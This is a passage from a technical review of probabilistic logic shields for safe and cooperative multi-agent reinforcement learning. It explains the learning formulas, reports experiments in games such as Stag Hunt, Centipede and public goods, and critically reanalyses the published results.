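Yang and colleagues train their agents with policy gradient methods, which adjust a neural network's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. An ordinary policy gradient method changes the parameters in the direction

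E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where Ψₜ is an estimate of the return that follows the action at time t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely.

Combining this method with a shield that rejects actions creates a mismatch. The agent acts according to the shielded policy, but the update adjusts the base policy as if that policy had chosen the actions. Such an update is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent sometimes tries every action the base policy could choose, and the shield prevents this. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with this mismatch ended up with worse policies than they could have learned, even with perfect information about safety.

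The solution is to replace π with π⁺ in the formula, so that the update adjusts the policy that actually acts. The algorithm then has to calculate how a small change in the network's parameters affects the shielded probabilities. It can do this because the compiled program contains only additions and multiplications, which are easy to differentiate.

This alone is not enough when the shield is soft, because the learner can cancel the shield's effect. Under the softened Stag Hunt rule, an agent that would earn most by hunting stag only 10% of the time could learn a base policy that hunts stag 1.1% of the time, which the shield would raise to 10%. As long as every action has a nonzero safety probability, some base policy produces almost any shielded policy the learner might want. A soft shield therefore changes where learning starts and how it proceeds, but not which policy earns the most.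 In a social dilemma, where defecting always earns more reward, the agent would still have a reason to learn to defect again.

Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is zero for a perfectly safe policy and grows as the policy becomes less safe. In the Stag Hunt example, the shielded policy with a safety of 0.743 has a penalty of 0.30, and a policy with a safety of 0.28 would have one of 1.27. The full method, which they call probabilistic logic policy gradient, changes the parameters in the direction

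E[ Σₜ ( Ψₜ ∇ log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe | sₜ) ) ]

The coefficient α, which is at least 0, sets the weight of safety relative to reward. Yang and colleagues print a minus sign in front of α, but this is probably a mistake, because it would make the agent less safe and they describe the term as a penalty on unsafe policies. In the IJCAI conference version, they describe the aim as maximising a weighted combination of safety and expected return, so an agent may accept some violations if they bring in enough reward.

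The program computes the safety of every available action at once, so the agent can learn about risky actions without taking them. This advantage disappears when the rule is strict. If hunting hare has a safety of 0, the shielded agent hunts stag with probability 1 regardless of the base policy. The shielded agent's safety is also always 1, so a small change to the base policy affects neither term in the formula, and training with the formula does not move the base policy away from hunting hare. If a designer later removed the shield, the agent might hunt hare as often as it would have before training.

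Yang and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in every state. The proof concerns a single agent in an environment that does not change.

### The version for value-based learners

Other algorithms learn values instead of adjusting a policy directly. They estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and then mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Temporal-difference learning improves these estimates after each step by comparing Q(s, a) with the reward that the agent received plus the estimated value of the next state. Chatterji and Acar extended the shield to such learners in a method they call probabilistic logic temporal-difference learning. It minimises the loss

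L = E[ (r + γX − Q(s, a))² − α log P_π⁺(safe | s) ]

The squared term is the usual error, where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and X is the estimated value of the next state. X is the highest estimate among the possible next actions in the Q-learning version, and the estimate for the action the agent takes next in the version based on the SARSA algorithm. The rest of the loss is Yang and colleagues' safety penalty, again weighted by α.

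Chatterji and Acar prove that this method converges to the best policy among those that never take an unsafe action. The proof assumes perfect sensors and rules that contain no probabilities, so every action has a safety of either 0 or 1. The shielded agent then takes only safe actions, so its safety is always 1. The logarithm of that safety is 0, which leaves only the ordinary loss. Standard results for temporal-difference learning then apply if the agent keeps trying every safe action and its updates shrink at a suitable rate.

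The proof covers learners that store their estimates in a table. Chatterji and Acar extend it to linear functions by citing an earlier analysis, and say that convergence for neural networks, which all their experiments used, remains an open question. Like the proof for policy gradients, this proof also assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't cover several agents learning together.

### Tests with noisy sensors

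Yang and colleagues tested the policy gradient version on three kinds of game, each in an easier and a harder form. In *Stars*, an agent collects stars on a 15 by 15 grid without walking into fires. *Pacman* is similar, but the fires move. In *Car Racing*, a car has to follow a track without driving onto the grass. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every experiment five times.

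They compared their method with three others. The first was an unshielded agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. The second had a shield that rejected unsafe actions, and the third had the same shield but occasionally let any action through. The shielded agents all used the same sensors, neural networks with an accuracy above 99%, but the rejecting shields had to round the readings to 0 or 1.

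The table shows results averaged over the six games with these noisy sensors. Yang and colleagues scaled each game's returns and violations to run from 0 to 1.

| | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Rejecting shield | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Rejecting shield with random exceptions | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Probabilistic logic shield | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The probabilistic logic shield had the fewest violations and did not cost the agents any reward on average. (Yang and colleagues put its violations 51.3% below those of the unshielded agent. This looks like a difference in points on the 0 to 1 scale, not a relative reduction, though it doesn't match these averages exactly.)

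The advantage varied considerably between games. In the two versions of *Pacman*, violations with the probabilistic logic shield were 0.65 and 0.59, hardly better than the 0.65 and 0.62 with the rejecting shield with exceptions. The largest gains came in *Car Racing*, where the ordinary rejecting shield did worse than no shield. Even with perfect sensors, its violations were 0.84 and 0.67, compared with 0.60 and 0.55 without a shield and 0.21 and 0.17 with the probabilistic logic shield.

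Yang and colleagues attribute this to the car's inertia. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed, so a move that looks safe can still carry the car off the track. They think an agent must be able to act a little unsafely to learn this, which the rejecting shield prevented. This explanation fits the results with noisy sensors better than those with perfect sensors. With perfect sensors, both shields forbid exactly the same actions, so the difference more likely comes from the mismatch in how the agent with the rejecting shield learns.

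Yang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the learning formula separately. With noisy sensors, average violations were 0.49 without the safety penalty, 0.55 with only the penalty, and 0.33 with both. The penalty's weight, α, made little difference between 0.1 and 1, where violations averaged 0.35 to 0.37. This is reassuring because they had picked the α with the fewest violations for each game, which could have made their method look better than it was. Raising α to 5 made the agents both less safe and less successful, with average violations rising to 0.60 and the return falling to 0.30.

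### CartSafe, where the shield sometimes made no difference

Before testing two-player games, Chatterji and Acar tested both learning methods on a single-agent task called *CartSafe*. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it, and must stay out of the outermost quarter of the track on either side. The shield acts only when the cart is already in one of these zones. It then treats pushing the cart further out as unsafe, with a risk that grows with the cart's distance from the centre.

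Without a shield, the policy gradient agents reached a safety score of about 0.88, because they learned to balance the pole but not always near the centre. Shielded agents reached nearly perfect safety within 10 training episodes, whatever the weight of the penalty. The unshielded agents earned more reward, though their results varied more.

The shield did not significantly change the safety of the value-based agents with either α = 1 or α = 5. Chatterji and Acar suggest that the rule may have been easy to follow, since safety scores were generally above 0.9 with or without a shield. They also note that these agents learn about safety only from the penalty, whereas the policy gradient agents also learn about it from the shielded policy.

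The reweighting formula suggests another reason. Some of the value-based agents used ε-greedy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value except in a small share ε of cases, when it picks at random. Late in training, ε was about 2%, so with two actions the less preferred one had a probability of about 1%. Suppose the preferred action pushes the cart further into a forbidden zone and has a safety of 0.4, while turning back has a safety of 1. If the shield reweights these probabilities, the chance of turning back rises from 1% to 2.5%. The shield would have a large effect only near the edge of the track, where pushing further out has a safety close to 0. At a safety of 0.01, the chance of turning back would rise to about 50%.

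### Looking only one step ahead

The shields in these tests evaluate an action mainly by its immediate consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank shield, by contrast, computes in advance which actions could make a violation unavoidable later. A probabilistic logic shield can look further ahead if the designer adds future moves to the program, but the program then grows very quickly, as Yang and colleagues measured in *Pacman*.

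| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds to evaluate | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – | – |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations considerably and also raised the return. With four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds, and Yang and colleagues report no training results for that setting. The designer also has to describe how the environment may change over the steps the shield looks ahead. The two-step shield assumed that the agent would stand still after its first move and that the fires could move to any neighbouring cell.

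This limit matters little for a rule such as "never hunt hare", but it matters for a rule that an agent can break through a series of individually harmless moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating is safe at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may be too close to stop.

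### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Ascari and colleagues apply the shield to options, behaviours that last for several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and, for each state, the probability that it ends there. The agent chooses an option, follows it until it ends and then chooses another.

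The safety of an option o that starts in state s is the probability that every step of it is safe:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … ]

The product runs over all the steps of the option, and the average E is over the different ways the option could unfold. Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities assumes that once the states and actions are known, whether one step is safe doesn't depend on whether another was. An option with five steps, each 90% safe, is about 59% safe overall. The shield then reweights the options with the same formula Yang and colleagues use for single actions.

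Calculating this average directly would require a model of the environment, which probabilistic logic shields were meant to avoid. Ascari and colleagues therefore have the agent learn it from experience. If an action a leads from s to s′, then the safety of the whole option is the average of

P(safe | s, a) × [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o) ]

where β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′. If it ends there, only the current step counts. If it continues, the agent multiplies the safety of the current step by that of the rest. Ascari and colleagues prove that exactly one set of safety values satisfies this equation in every state, provided that no option lasts longer than some fixed number of steps.

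A safety critic learns these values by temporal-difference learning. The ordinary one-step shield gives the safety of the current step, and the critic estimates the safety of the remaining steps. Suppose the current step has a safety of 0.9, the option continues, and the critic's estimate for the remaining steps is 0.8. The target is their product, 0.72, and the critic moves its estimate for the current state part of the way towards it. The correct values don't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can learn them before or during the main training.

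Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where an agent has to drive from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand along the shortest route. The large map also has a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route is a long detour. On a smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move 30% of the time whatever it chooses, which makes late braking dangerous. The agent has four options, one for each direction, and each drives it to the next junction that way.

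They compared their agents with five others. Two chose single moves, one without a shield and one under a one-step probabilistic logic shield. The other three chose options. One of these was unshielded, one received a fixed penalty in its reward for violations, and one received a penalty whose weight adjusted during training (a Lagrangian method). They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and repeated every experiment ten times.

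On the smaller map, every agent learned to reach the goal. The agent with the option shield committed 98% fewer violations than the one with the one-step shield if its critic had learned beforehand, and 75% fewer if the critic learned during the main training. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Of the other agents, only the unshielded one that chose options and the one with the Lagrangian method reached it consistently. With a critic that learned during the main training, the agent with the option shield committed 87% fewer violations than the first of these and 83% fewer than the second. With a critic that had learned beforehand, it committed almost no violations.

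The smaller map gives the fairer comparison with the one-step shield, because on the large map the agents that chose single moves had to find a long route before earning any reward, and they failed with or without a shield. The results for critics that learned beforehand leave out any violations during that earlier learning. Such a critic learns from options that an agent has already carried out, including unsafe ones, so some violations may happen earlier rather than be avoided, unless the agent can practise in a simulator.

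Ascari and colleagues gave their agents a suitable set of options, correct rules and perfect sensors, and tested them in only one simulator. Each agent was also the only one learning. An option's safety depends on how the environment responds to it, so in a game between several learners, the critic's estimates would go out of date as the other agents changed their behaviour.

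## How does the definition of the constraint change the cooperation that results?

A shield enforces whatever rule its designer writes, so the same method can produce very different behaviour. Chatterji and Acar wrote rules for four games and trained pairs of agents under them, in a study published in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024), the first version of the study, contains the full rules.

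In these experiments, both agents had shields with the same rule. Most of the agents learned with PPO, and Chatterji and Acar compared them with pairs that had no shield. Except where noted, the figures are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

### Two rules for the Stag Hunt

Chatterji and Acar tried two rules in the Stag Hunt, with agents playing episodes of 25 rounds. One rule was "never hunt hare". The other was meant to keep the agents at the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with 60% probability.

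| Rule | Reward per round | Share of choices that were stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Never hunt hare | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep to the mixed equilibrium | 2.57 | 0.58 |

The unshielded agents settled on the worse equilibrium, as expected from the payoffs when agents start by choosing at random. Agents shielded by the rule "never hunt hare" got the best possible outcome in every round.

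That second result follows from the rule alone, because "never hunt hare" is a deterministic shield that leaves the agent only one permitted action. Untrained agents would also have earned 5.00. The experiment confirms that the software works, and the unshielded runs show that there was a problem to solve, but neither is evidence that the shielded agents learned to cooperate.

A designer can write a deterministic shield for any fixed choice of actions, good or bad. "Never hunt stag" would hold both agents at 2 a round as firmly as "never hunt hare" holds them at 5. Two shields that made one agent hunt stag and the other hunt hare would give them −1 and 3, and that outcome is not an equilibrium. Whether a shield selects an equilibrium or overrides one therefore depends on the game. It selects one if neither agent would gain by breaking the rule while its partner kept to it. Under "never hunt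 hare", an agent that broke the rule would cut its own reward from 5 to 3.

### A rule that should have had no effect

The mixed equilibrium is harder to enforce because it concerns how often an agent takes each action. No single choice of stag or hare breaks a rule to hunt stag 60% of the time. Chatterji and Acar therefore had the shield record the agent's last 50 actions and compare the share of each action with its target, which is 0.6 for stag and 0.4 for hare. Each action is unsafe in proportion to the gap between its share and its target.

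As printed, this rule cannot change the agent's behaviour. Let p be the share of the last 50 actions that were stag. The share of hare is then 1 − p, and the two gaps are

stag: |0.6 − p|
hare: |0.4 − (1 − p)| = |p − 0.6|

These are the same number, so call it d. Both actions have a safety of 1 − d, and so does any mixture of them. The reweighting formula gives

π⁺(stag) = π(stag) × (1 − d) / (1 − d) = π(stag)

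Suppose an agent has hunted stag in 10 of its last 50 rounds. Stag's share is 0.2, which is 0.4 too low, and hare's share is 0.8, which is 0.4 too high. The shield gives both actions a safety of 0.6, so the agent's probabilities don't change. The safety penalty in the learning formula doesn't help either. It equals −log(1 − d), which depends on the agent's past actions and is the same for every policy it could adopt now, so it doesn't favor any policy during learning.

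Agents under this rule should therefore have behaved like unshielded agents, which hunted stag 1% of the time, but they reportedly hunted stag 58% of the time. They seem to have mixed their actions roughly as intended, which the printed rule can't explain. Two players who each hunt stag independently 58% of the time earn about 2.52 a round, close to the reported 2.57. A split between runs would have produced a higher reward. If three of the five pairs had always hunted stag and two had always hunted hare, the share of stag would have been 60%, but the average reward would have been 3.8. The study gives an address for its code, which would show what these shields actually computed.

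A rule for this purpose has to distinguish hunting stag too often from hunting it too rarely. It could make an action unsafe only when its share is above the target. In the example, stag would then have a safety of 1 and hare a safety of 0.6. If the base policy hunts stag 20% of the time, the shield would raise that to 29%.

Even a working version would have to constantly counteract what the agents learn, because any drift away from 60% tends to grow. Chatterji and Acar think this instability explains the high variability they saw under the mixed rule. The players also do poorly at this equilibrium, earning 2.6 a round when they could earn 5. The study used the equilibrium to test whether a shield can steer agents to one chosen in advance, but the test is hard to interpret until someone explains the discrepancy.

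### The Centipede game

In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop while a pot of money grows. A player who stops takes half the pot plus 1, and the other player gets half the pot minus 1. If neither player stops, they split the final pot equally. In Chatterji and Acar's version, the pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 each time a player continues. The game lasts at most 50 steps, with one turn per player in each step.

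The shield's rule was "never stop". Shielded agents earned 100.5 each, and unshielded agents trained with PPO earned 42.35 on average. Like "never hunt hare", this rule permits only one action, so 100.5 is each player's payoff for a complete game. The players continue 100 times over 50 steps, the pot grows from 1 to 201, and each player takes half.

By the textbook argument, rational players stop at once. If the pot is p and the other player will stop on the next turn, stopping now pays p/2 + 1. Continuing raises the pot to p + 2 but pays this player half of that minus 1, or p/2, so stopping is better by 1. If the player with the last turn will stop, the other player should therefore stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, including the first. Chatterji and Acar use this argument to present the shield as making agents cooperate against their dominant strategy.

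The payoffs don't quite support this claim. At the last turn the pot is 199. A player who stops gets 199/2 + 1 = 100.5, and a player who continues gets half of 201, which is also 100.5. The last player therefore has no reason to stop, and if it continues, no one has a reason to stop earlier. This makes "always continue" an equilibrium, along with "stop at once". Stopping is also not a dominant strategy for the first player, who earns 1.5 by stopping and 100.5 if both players continue to the end.

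This depends on the pot growing by exactly 2 each turn. If it grew by 1.9, the last player would gain by stopping, and the textbook argument would hold. If it grew by 2.1, the last player would lose by stopping, and continuing to the end would be a strict equilibrium. In Chatterji and Acar's version, the last player does equally well either way, so the rule "never stop" selects an equilibrium only because of this tie. With slightly slower growth, the same rule would override the players' interests.

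The unshielded results fit this reading. Some of the unshielded PPO agents learned to continue through all 50 steps within 500 training episodes, and Chatterji and Acar expect that all of them would have with more training. The agents mostly struggled to find out what a complete game is worth. When both agents choose at random, they have a 25% chance of getting past each step, so they finish all 50 steps in about 1 in 10³⁰ games. Agents that explore this way learn from hundreds of games that end almost immediately with a small reward for whoever stopped.

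Value-based agents showed the same pattern. Without a shield, those that explored with the ε-greedy method chose almost entirely at random at first and never got far. Agents that chose actions in proportion to their estimated value (softmax exploration) did slightly better; some pairs finished the game, but most left early. With the shield, every type of value-based agent continued from the start. In this game, the shield gave agents experience that they would hardly ever have had by chance. Results with a deterministic shield don't show whether the agents would have gone on cooperating without it.

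### Public goods: one number in the rule

In the two-player public goods game, Chatterji and Acar drew each round's multiplier from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and ran separate experiments with different means. Each agent had an endowment of 2 and could see the current multiplier and what its partner did in the previous round. Training lasted 500 episodes of 25 rounds.

The shield keeps running estimates of the multiplier's mean and standard deviation. The rule treats defecting as unsafe if the estimated mean is at least 1, and cooperating as unsafe if it is below 1. The pot stops losing money for the group once the multiplier reaches 1, but each player still does better by defecting until it passes 2.

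The rule therefore overrides the equilibrium when the multiplier is between 1 and 2. If the multiplier averages 1.5, each agent expects 3 a round when both follow the rule, but could expect 3.5 by defecting alone. If Chatterji and Acar had set the threshold at 2 instead of 1, the rule would have required both agents to defect, and each would have received 2. The designer's choice of threshold determines whether the rule enforces cooperation or defection in this range.

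Chatterji and Acar say that the shield lets agents play the equilibrium for the expected multiplier and errs on the side of cooperation where "the rational strategy would be mixed". Calling the strategy mixed is misleading, because a mixed equilibrium requires both actions to have the same expected payoff, and in a single round with a multiplier between 1 and 2, defecting always has the higher payoff. In this range, the players' interests are mixed rather than their strategies, since each player wants the other to contribute but they conflict over who does.

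The rule also changes in strength from round to round. Its force depends on how close the current multiplier f is to the estimated mean m:

d = 1 − 2 × | Φ((f − m) / s) − 0.5 |

Here s is the estimated standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The forbidden action has a safety of 1 − d. When the multiplier equals the mean, d is 1 and the shield removes the forbidden action completely. When the multiplier is one standard deviation above or below the mean, d is 0.32 and the action's safety is 0.68. Once the estimates are accurate, d is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the action's average safety is 0.5. The constraint is therefore soft in nearly every round, unlike "never hunt hare" or "never stop".

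Because of uncertainty, Chatterji and Acar want the shield to guide agents firmly when the round is typical and to leave them freer when it isn't. As a side effect, the rule is weakest in the rounds where following it would cost the most. Suppose the mean is 1.5 and the current multiplier is 0.5. An agent that contributes its 2 gets back only 0.5 from its own contribution, and the pot shrinks for everyone. Since defecting still has a safety of 0.68, an agent can learn to defect in such rounds despite the shield.

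### Does following the average help the players?

Because the agents can see the current multiplier, a selfish agent can ignore the average, defecting when the multiplier is below 2 and cooperating when it is above. Chatterji and Acar found that unshielded agents learned to respond to the current multiplier, while shielded agents mostly followed the average, as the rule intended. They count this as a success even when the average was 0.5, where the shielded agents earned less, because the aim was for agents to obey the shield rather than follow the reward.

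The following table gives the expected reward per round, calculated from the payoffs, if both agents defect whenever the current multiplier is below 2, if both fully obey the shield's rule, and if both cooperate exactly when the current multiplier is above 1, which is best for the pair.

| Mean multiplier | Selfish play | Complete obedience | Best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
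| 1.5 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| 2.5 | 4.78 | 5.00 | 5.06 |
| 5.0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

These calculated values agree with the pattern Chatterji and Acar describe, in which shielded agents earned less than unshielded ones at a mean of 0.5 and at least as much at higher means.

The row for 1.5 is the most interesting because it is the social dilemma. Complete obedience produces far more cooperation there than selfish play, in which each agent would contribute in only 31% of rounds, yet the expected reward is practically the same. Under the rule, agents contribute when the pot grows, which helps both of them, but also when it shrinks, which hurts both. A rule that compared the current multiplier with 1 would avoid contributions when the pot shrinks and give an expected reward of 3.40. A high rate of cooperation in this game therefore does not by itself mean that the players are better off,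 because the rule uses an average even though the agents have better information.

Using an average also makes the shield switch between requiring cooperation and requiring defection when the true mean is close to 1, because its estimate moves back and forth across the threshold. In runs with a mean of exactly 1, shielded agents chose each action about half the time. They still earned more than the unshielded agents, but chance determined which norm applied at a given moment.

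### Weak and strong rules on a grid

The last game puts the Stag Hunt on a 5 by 5 grid, where cooperation takes several steps. Chatterji and Acar based it on a game by Peysakhovich and Lerer but had to build their own version because the original code isn't public. The grid has two agents, one stationary stag and two plants. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is. An agent that steps onto a plant earns 2. If both agents step onto the stag together, each earns 10, but an agent that steps onto it alone loses 2. A plant or stag reappears elsewhere after an agent reaches it, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

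Chatterji and Acar wrote a weak and a strong set of rules. Both shields have sensors for the direction of the stag, whether it is next to the agent, and whether it is next to the other agent. The learners can see the whole grid, so the shields have no information that the learners lack.

| Situation | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| The stag is not next to this agent | Any action | Move towards the stag |
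| The stag is next to this agent but not the other | Any action | Stay and wait |
| The stag is next to both agents | Move towards the stag | Move towards the stag |

(The weak program has an extra line that declares every action safe when the stag is not nearby. It changes nothing, because the only prohibition in the program already applies just when the stag is next to both agents.)

The returns below are totals for an episode, averaged over the two agents. The counts of failed solo hunts cover both agents together.

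| Rules | Return | Failed solo hunts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.71 | 5.50 |
| Weak | 68.48 | 14.25 |
| Strong | 386.86 | 11.07 |

The strong rules did more than five times as well as the weak ones, which did five times as well as no rules. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* describes the gap between strong and weak as "an order of magnitude", which overstates it. The paper's text gives five runs per condition, but the captions of this game's training curves give three.

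The return has only three components, so it is possible to work out what the agents under the strong rules were doing. With stags and plants counted per agent, the average return is

(10 × stags + 2 × plants − 2 × failed solo hunts) / 2

Under the strong rules, failed hunts reduced the return by 11.07 to 386.86, so stags and plants must have contributed 397.93. The unshielded agents likewise earned 19.21 from stags and plants, so they harvested at most 19 plants. Agents under the strong rules harvested fewer than that, so they must have made between 76 and 80 successful catches. Each joint hunt counts once for each agent, which gives nearly 40 joint hunts, or one every five steps. The new stag is about 3.3 steps away on average after a hunt, so the pair spent nearly the whole episode walking to the stag, waiting briefly for each other and hunting it.

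The strong rules prescribe this behavior. Every sensor reads either 0 or 1, so the program either permits an action or forbids it. It permits one move if the stag is straight ahead and two if the stag lies diagonally. An agent can pick up a plant only if one lies on its way. The shield isn't quite deterministic, but it leaves the learner little to decide beyond which of two equally short routes to take. The return of 386.86 is therefore good evidence that the designers wrote a good hunting plan, but weaker evidence about what the agents learned.

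The result for the weak rules is more informative because they apply only when the stag is next to both agents, so the agents have to learn for themselves to approach the stag and wait. Suppose both agents are beside the stag and the partner still chooses among its five actions at random. The partner will step onto the stag one time in five, so an agent that steps onto it earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 on average, much less than a plant is worth. Under the weak rules, the partner is certain to take part, and the same step earns 10. Because the shield removes the risk once both agents are beside the stag, the reward gives them a reason to learn to reach that position.

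The same arithmetic gives between 13 and 17 successful catches per episode for agents under the weak rules, if they took no more plants than the unshielded agents. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* reports about 14. That is modest compared with the number under the strong rules, though the agents hadn't finished learning after 500 episodes.

The strong rule set adds two instructions, one to approach the stag and one to wait, and Chatterji and Acar didn't test them separately. A rule that only made agents wait would be interesting to test, because it would prevent failed hunts while leaving the agents to discover where the rewards are.

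### Failed hunts and high safety scores

Agents had more failed solo hunts with either kind of shield than without one. This isn't surprising under the weak rules, which let an agent next to the stag do anything while its partner is elsewhere, including step onto the stag alone. Agents that have learned the value of stags spend more time near them and take more chances. Chatterji and Acar describe the agents as more willing to take risks as the possible rewards come to outweigh the penalties.

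The strong rules should prevent solo hunting, since an agent must wait until its partner is also beside the stag, yet there were still eleven failed hunts per episode. One possible explanation is that "next to" includes diagonal neighbours, which the description leaves open. In that case, when one agent is directly beside the stag and the other is diagonal to it, the rules require both to move towards it. The first agent steps onto the stag while the second only reaches a square beside it, so the first hunts alone and loses 2, even though both followed the rules. If diagonal neighbours don't count, the printed rules should have prevented almost every such failure.

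The safety scores under both rule sets were about 0.95. The shield's program calculates this score as the probability that the agent's action satisfies the rules, so it doesn't count failed hunts or anything else that happens in the game. Under the weak rules, a solo hunt has a safety score of 1. Agents with a score of about 0.95 were penalised more than twice as often as agents without a shield, so a high score doesn't mean that agents rarely come to harm.

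The scores are also lower than they should be. With sensors that read only 0 or 1, reweighting removes every forbidden action, so a shielded agent should score exactly 1 from the first step as long as at least one action is permitted. The printed programs don't explain the scores of 0.95. Chatterji and Acar also report that safety under the strong rules rose during training, which couldn't happen if the agents complied fully from the start. Both results would make sense if the scores described the base policies before shielding, but the study presents them as the safety of the shielded agents.

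Scores from different shields are not comparable either, because the shields require different behavior. An agent that spends the whole episode collecting plants at the far end of the grid gets a perfect score under the weak rules, which never apply to it, but breaks one of the strong rules at almost every step. A score of 0.95 under the weak rules and 0.94 under the strong ones would therefore not show which agents were safer or more cooperative.

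The same problem appears in the Stag Hunt. Chatterji and Acar score all the agents with the program for "never hunt hare", including those whose own rule asks for the mixed equilibrium. This puts all the agents on one scale, the share of stag choices. But an agent that followed the mixed rule perfectly would score only 0.6, and one that broke it by always hunting stag would score 1. Whichever program is used for scoring, a high score shows only that behaviour agrees with that program, not that it was the right program to write.

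The better evidence in these experiments therefore comes from quantities that the shields don't define, such as the agents' rewards and the number of stags they catch. These show large benefits in the Stag Hunt, the Centipede game and the grid world. They are less favourable in the public goods game, where the rule increases cooperation at a mean multiplier of 1.5 but, by the calculation above, adds hardly any reward if the agents obey it completely.

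### Hand-written rules and larger groups

Chatterji and Acar value shields for predictable behaviour as well as reward. In the public goods game, shielded agents varied less between runs than unshielded ones when the mean multiplier was 0.5 or 5. A probabilistic logic shield also needs less knowledge of the environment than earlier multi-agent shields did. Since each agent has its own shield, a designer can give different agents different rules, or leave some without any.

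Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that each rule depends on an expert who knows in advance what good behaviour looks like, which is harder to know in environments that are complicated or change quickly. The strong rules for the grid worked better than the weak ones but required more of this knowledge. Hand-written rules may also contain biases or leave important terms undefined, as "next to" perhaps was here. Evaluating the programs takes more computation as the number of states and actions grows, and they consider this prohibitive for real-world use with existing methods. They would like future systems to learn and update their own constraints.

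Their first version tested only pairs of agents and left larger groups for later work. The later version adds trends for groups of two to five agents. Group size matters for a rule of this kind because it changes the payoffs of the public goods game. A player gains individually by contributing only when the multiplier exceeds the number of players, so the threshold is 2 for a pair and 5 for a group of five. A rule that requires cooperation from a multiplier of 1 upwards would therefore override the equilibrium over a range four times as wide in the larger group. The incentive to break the rule also grows. With an endowment of 2 and a multiplier of 1.5, a player gains 0.5 by defecting in a pair and 1.4 in a group of five, although full cooperation gives each player 3 in both cases. A deterministic shield would hold regardless, but a soft one would have to overcome nearly three times the incentive.

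## What happens when only some of the agents are shielded?

In the experiments described so far, both agents had a shield with the same rule. In practice, designers can usually shield only their own agents. Chatterji and Acar therefore also tested partial shielding, in which only some agents in a group have a shield. Whether the shielded agents can influence the unshielded ones depends first on the game.

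### One bound player in the Stag Hunt

If one player in the Stag Hunt has the rule "never hunt hare" and the other has no rule, the unshielded player earns 5 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so its best reply is stag. One shield can therefore move both players to the better equilibrium. This may take a while if the unshielded player has already settled on hare. If it tries stag only once in a thousand rounds, and each episode has 25 rounds, it gets one chance to learn every 40 episodes.

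Shielding one player can also lead the other away from cooperation. If a shield forced one player to hunt hare, the unshielded player would earn 2 from hunting hare and −1 from hunting stag, so it would hunt hare too.

Peysakhovich and Lerer found that a milder intervention on one agent can also move both. They left the agent's actions alone and changed what it tries to maximise, to

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

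where Rᵢ is its own reward, Rⱼ is its partner's, and α is the weight it gives to the partner. They prove that if either player's α is high enough, joint hunting is the only stable outcome of learning in a two-player Stag Hunt. In their simulations, changing one agent worked almost as well as changing both, though neither guaranteed success.

With Chatterji and Acar's payoffs, a selfish agent prefers the stag only if its partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time. For an agent that weighs both rewards equally (α = 0.5), the threshold is 20%. Untrained agents hunt stag about 50% of the time, so this agent learns to hunt stag, which gives its selfish partner a reason to do the same. The agent would need an α above 0.75 to prefer the stag even with a partner that never hunts it. A strict shield makes the agent hunt stag whatever its partner does.

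### More players and weaker influence

In a larger group, the effect of one shield depends on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested groups of five in which each agent chose one action per round and played it against every agent it was connected to. In a fully connected group, each free agent has four partners and, with the payoffs above, prefers stag only if more than 60% of them hunt stag. If the free agents have all settled on hare, it takes three shielded agents to make stag the better choice, because two make up only half of each free agent's partners.

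In a star-shaped group, four agents each play only with a central one, so shielding the central agent gives all four a reason to switch. Shielding one outer agent changes only a quarter of the central agent's games, so no agent switches. Peysakhovich and Lerer found a similar pattern with prosocial agents. Making the central agent of a star prosocial could have a large effect, while in the fully connected group even many prosocial agents sometimes had none.

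They saw the same weakness in the weak-link game, where five players each choose an effort eᵢ between 0 and 5 and receive

A × (lowest effort in the group) − eᵢ

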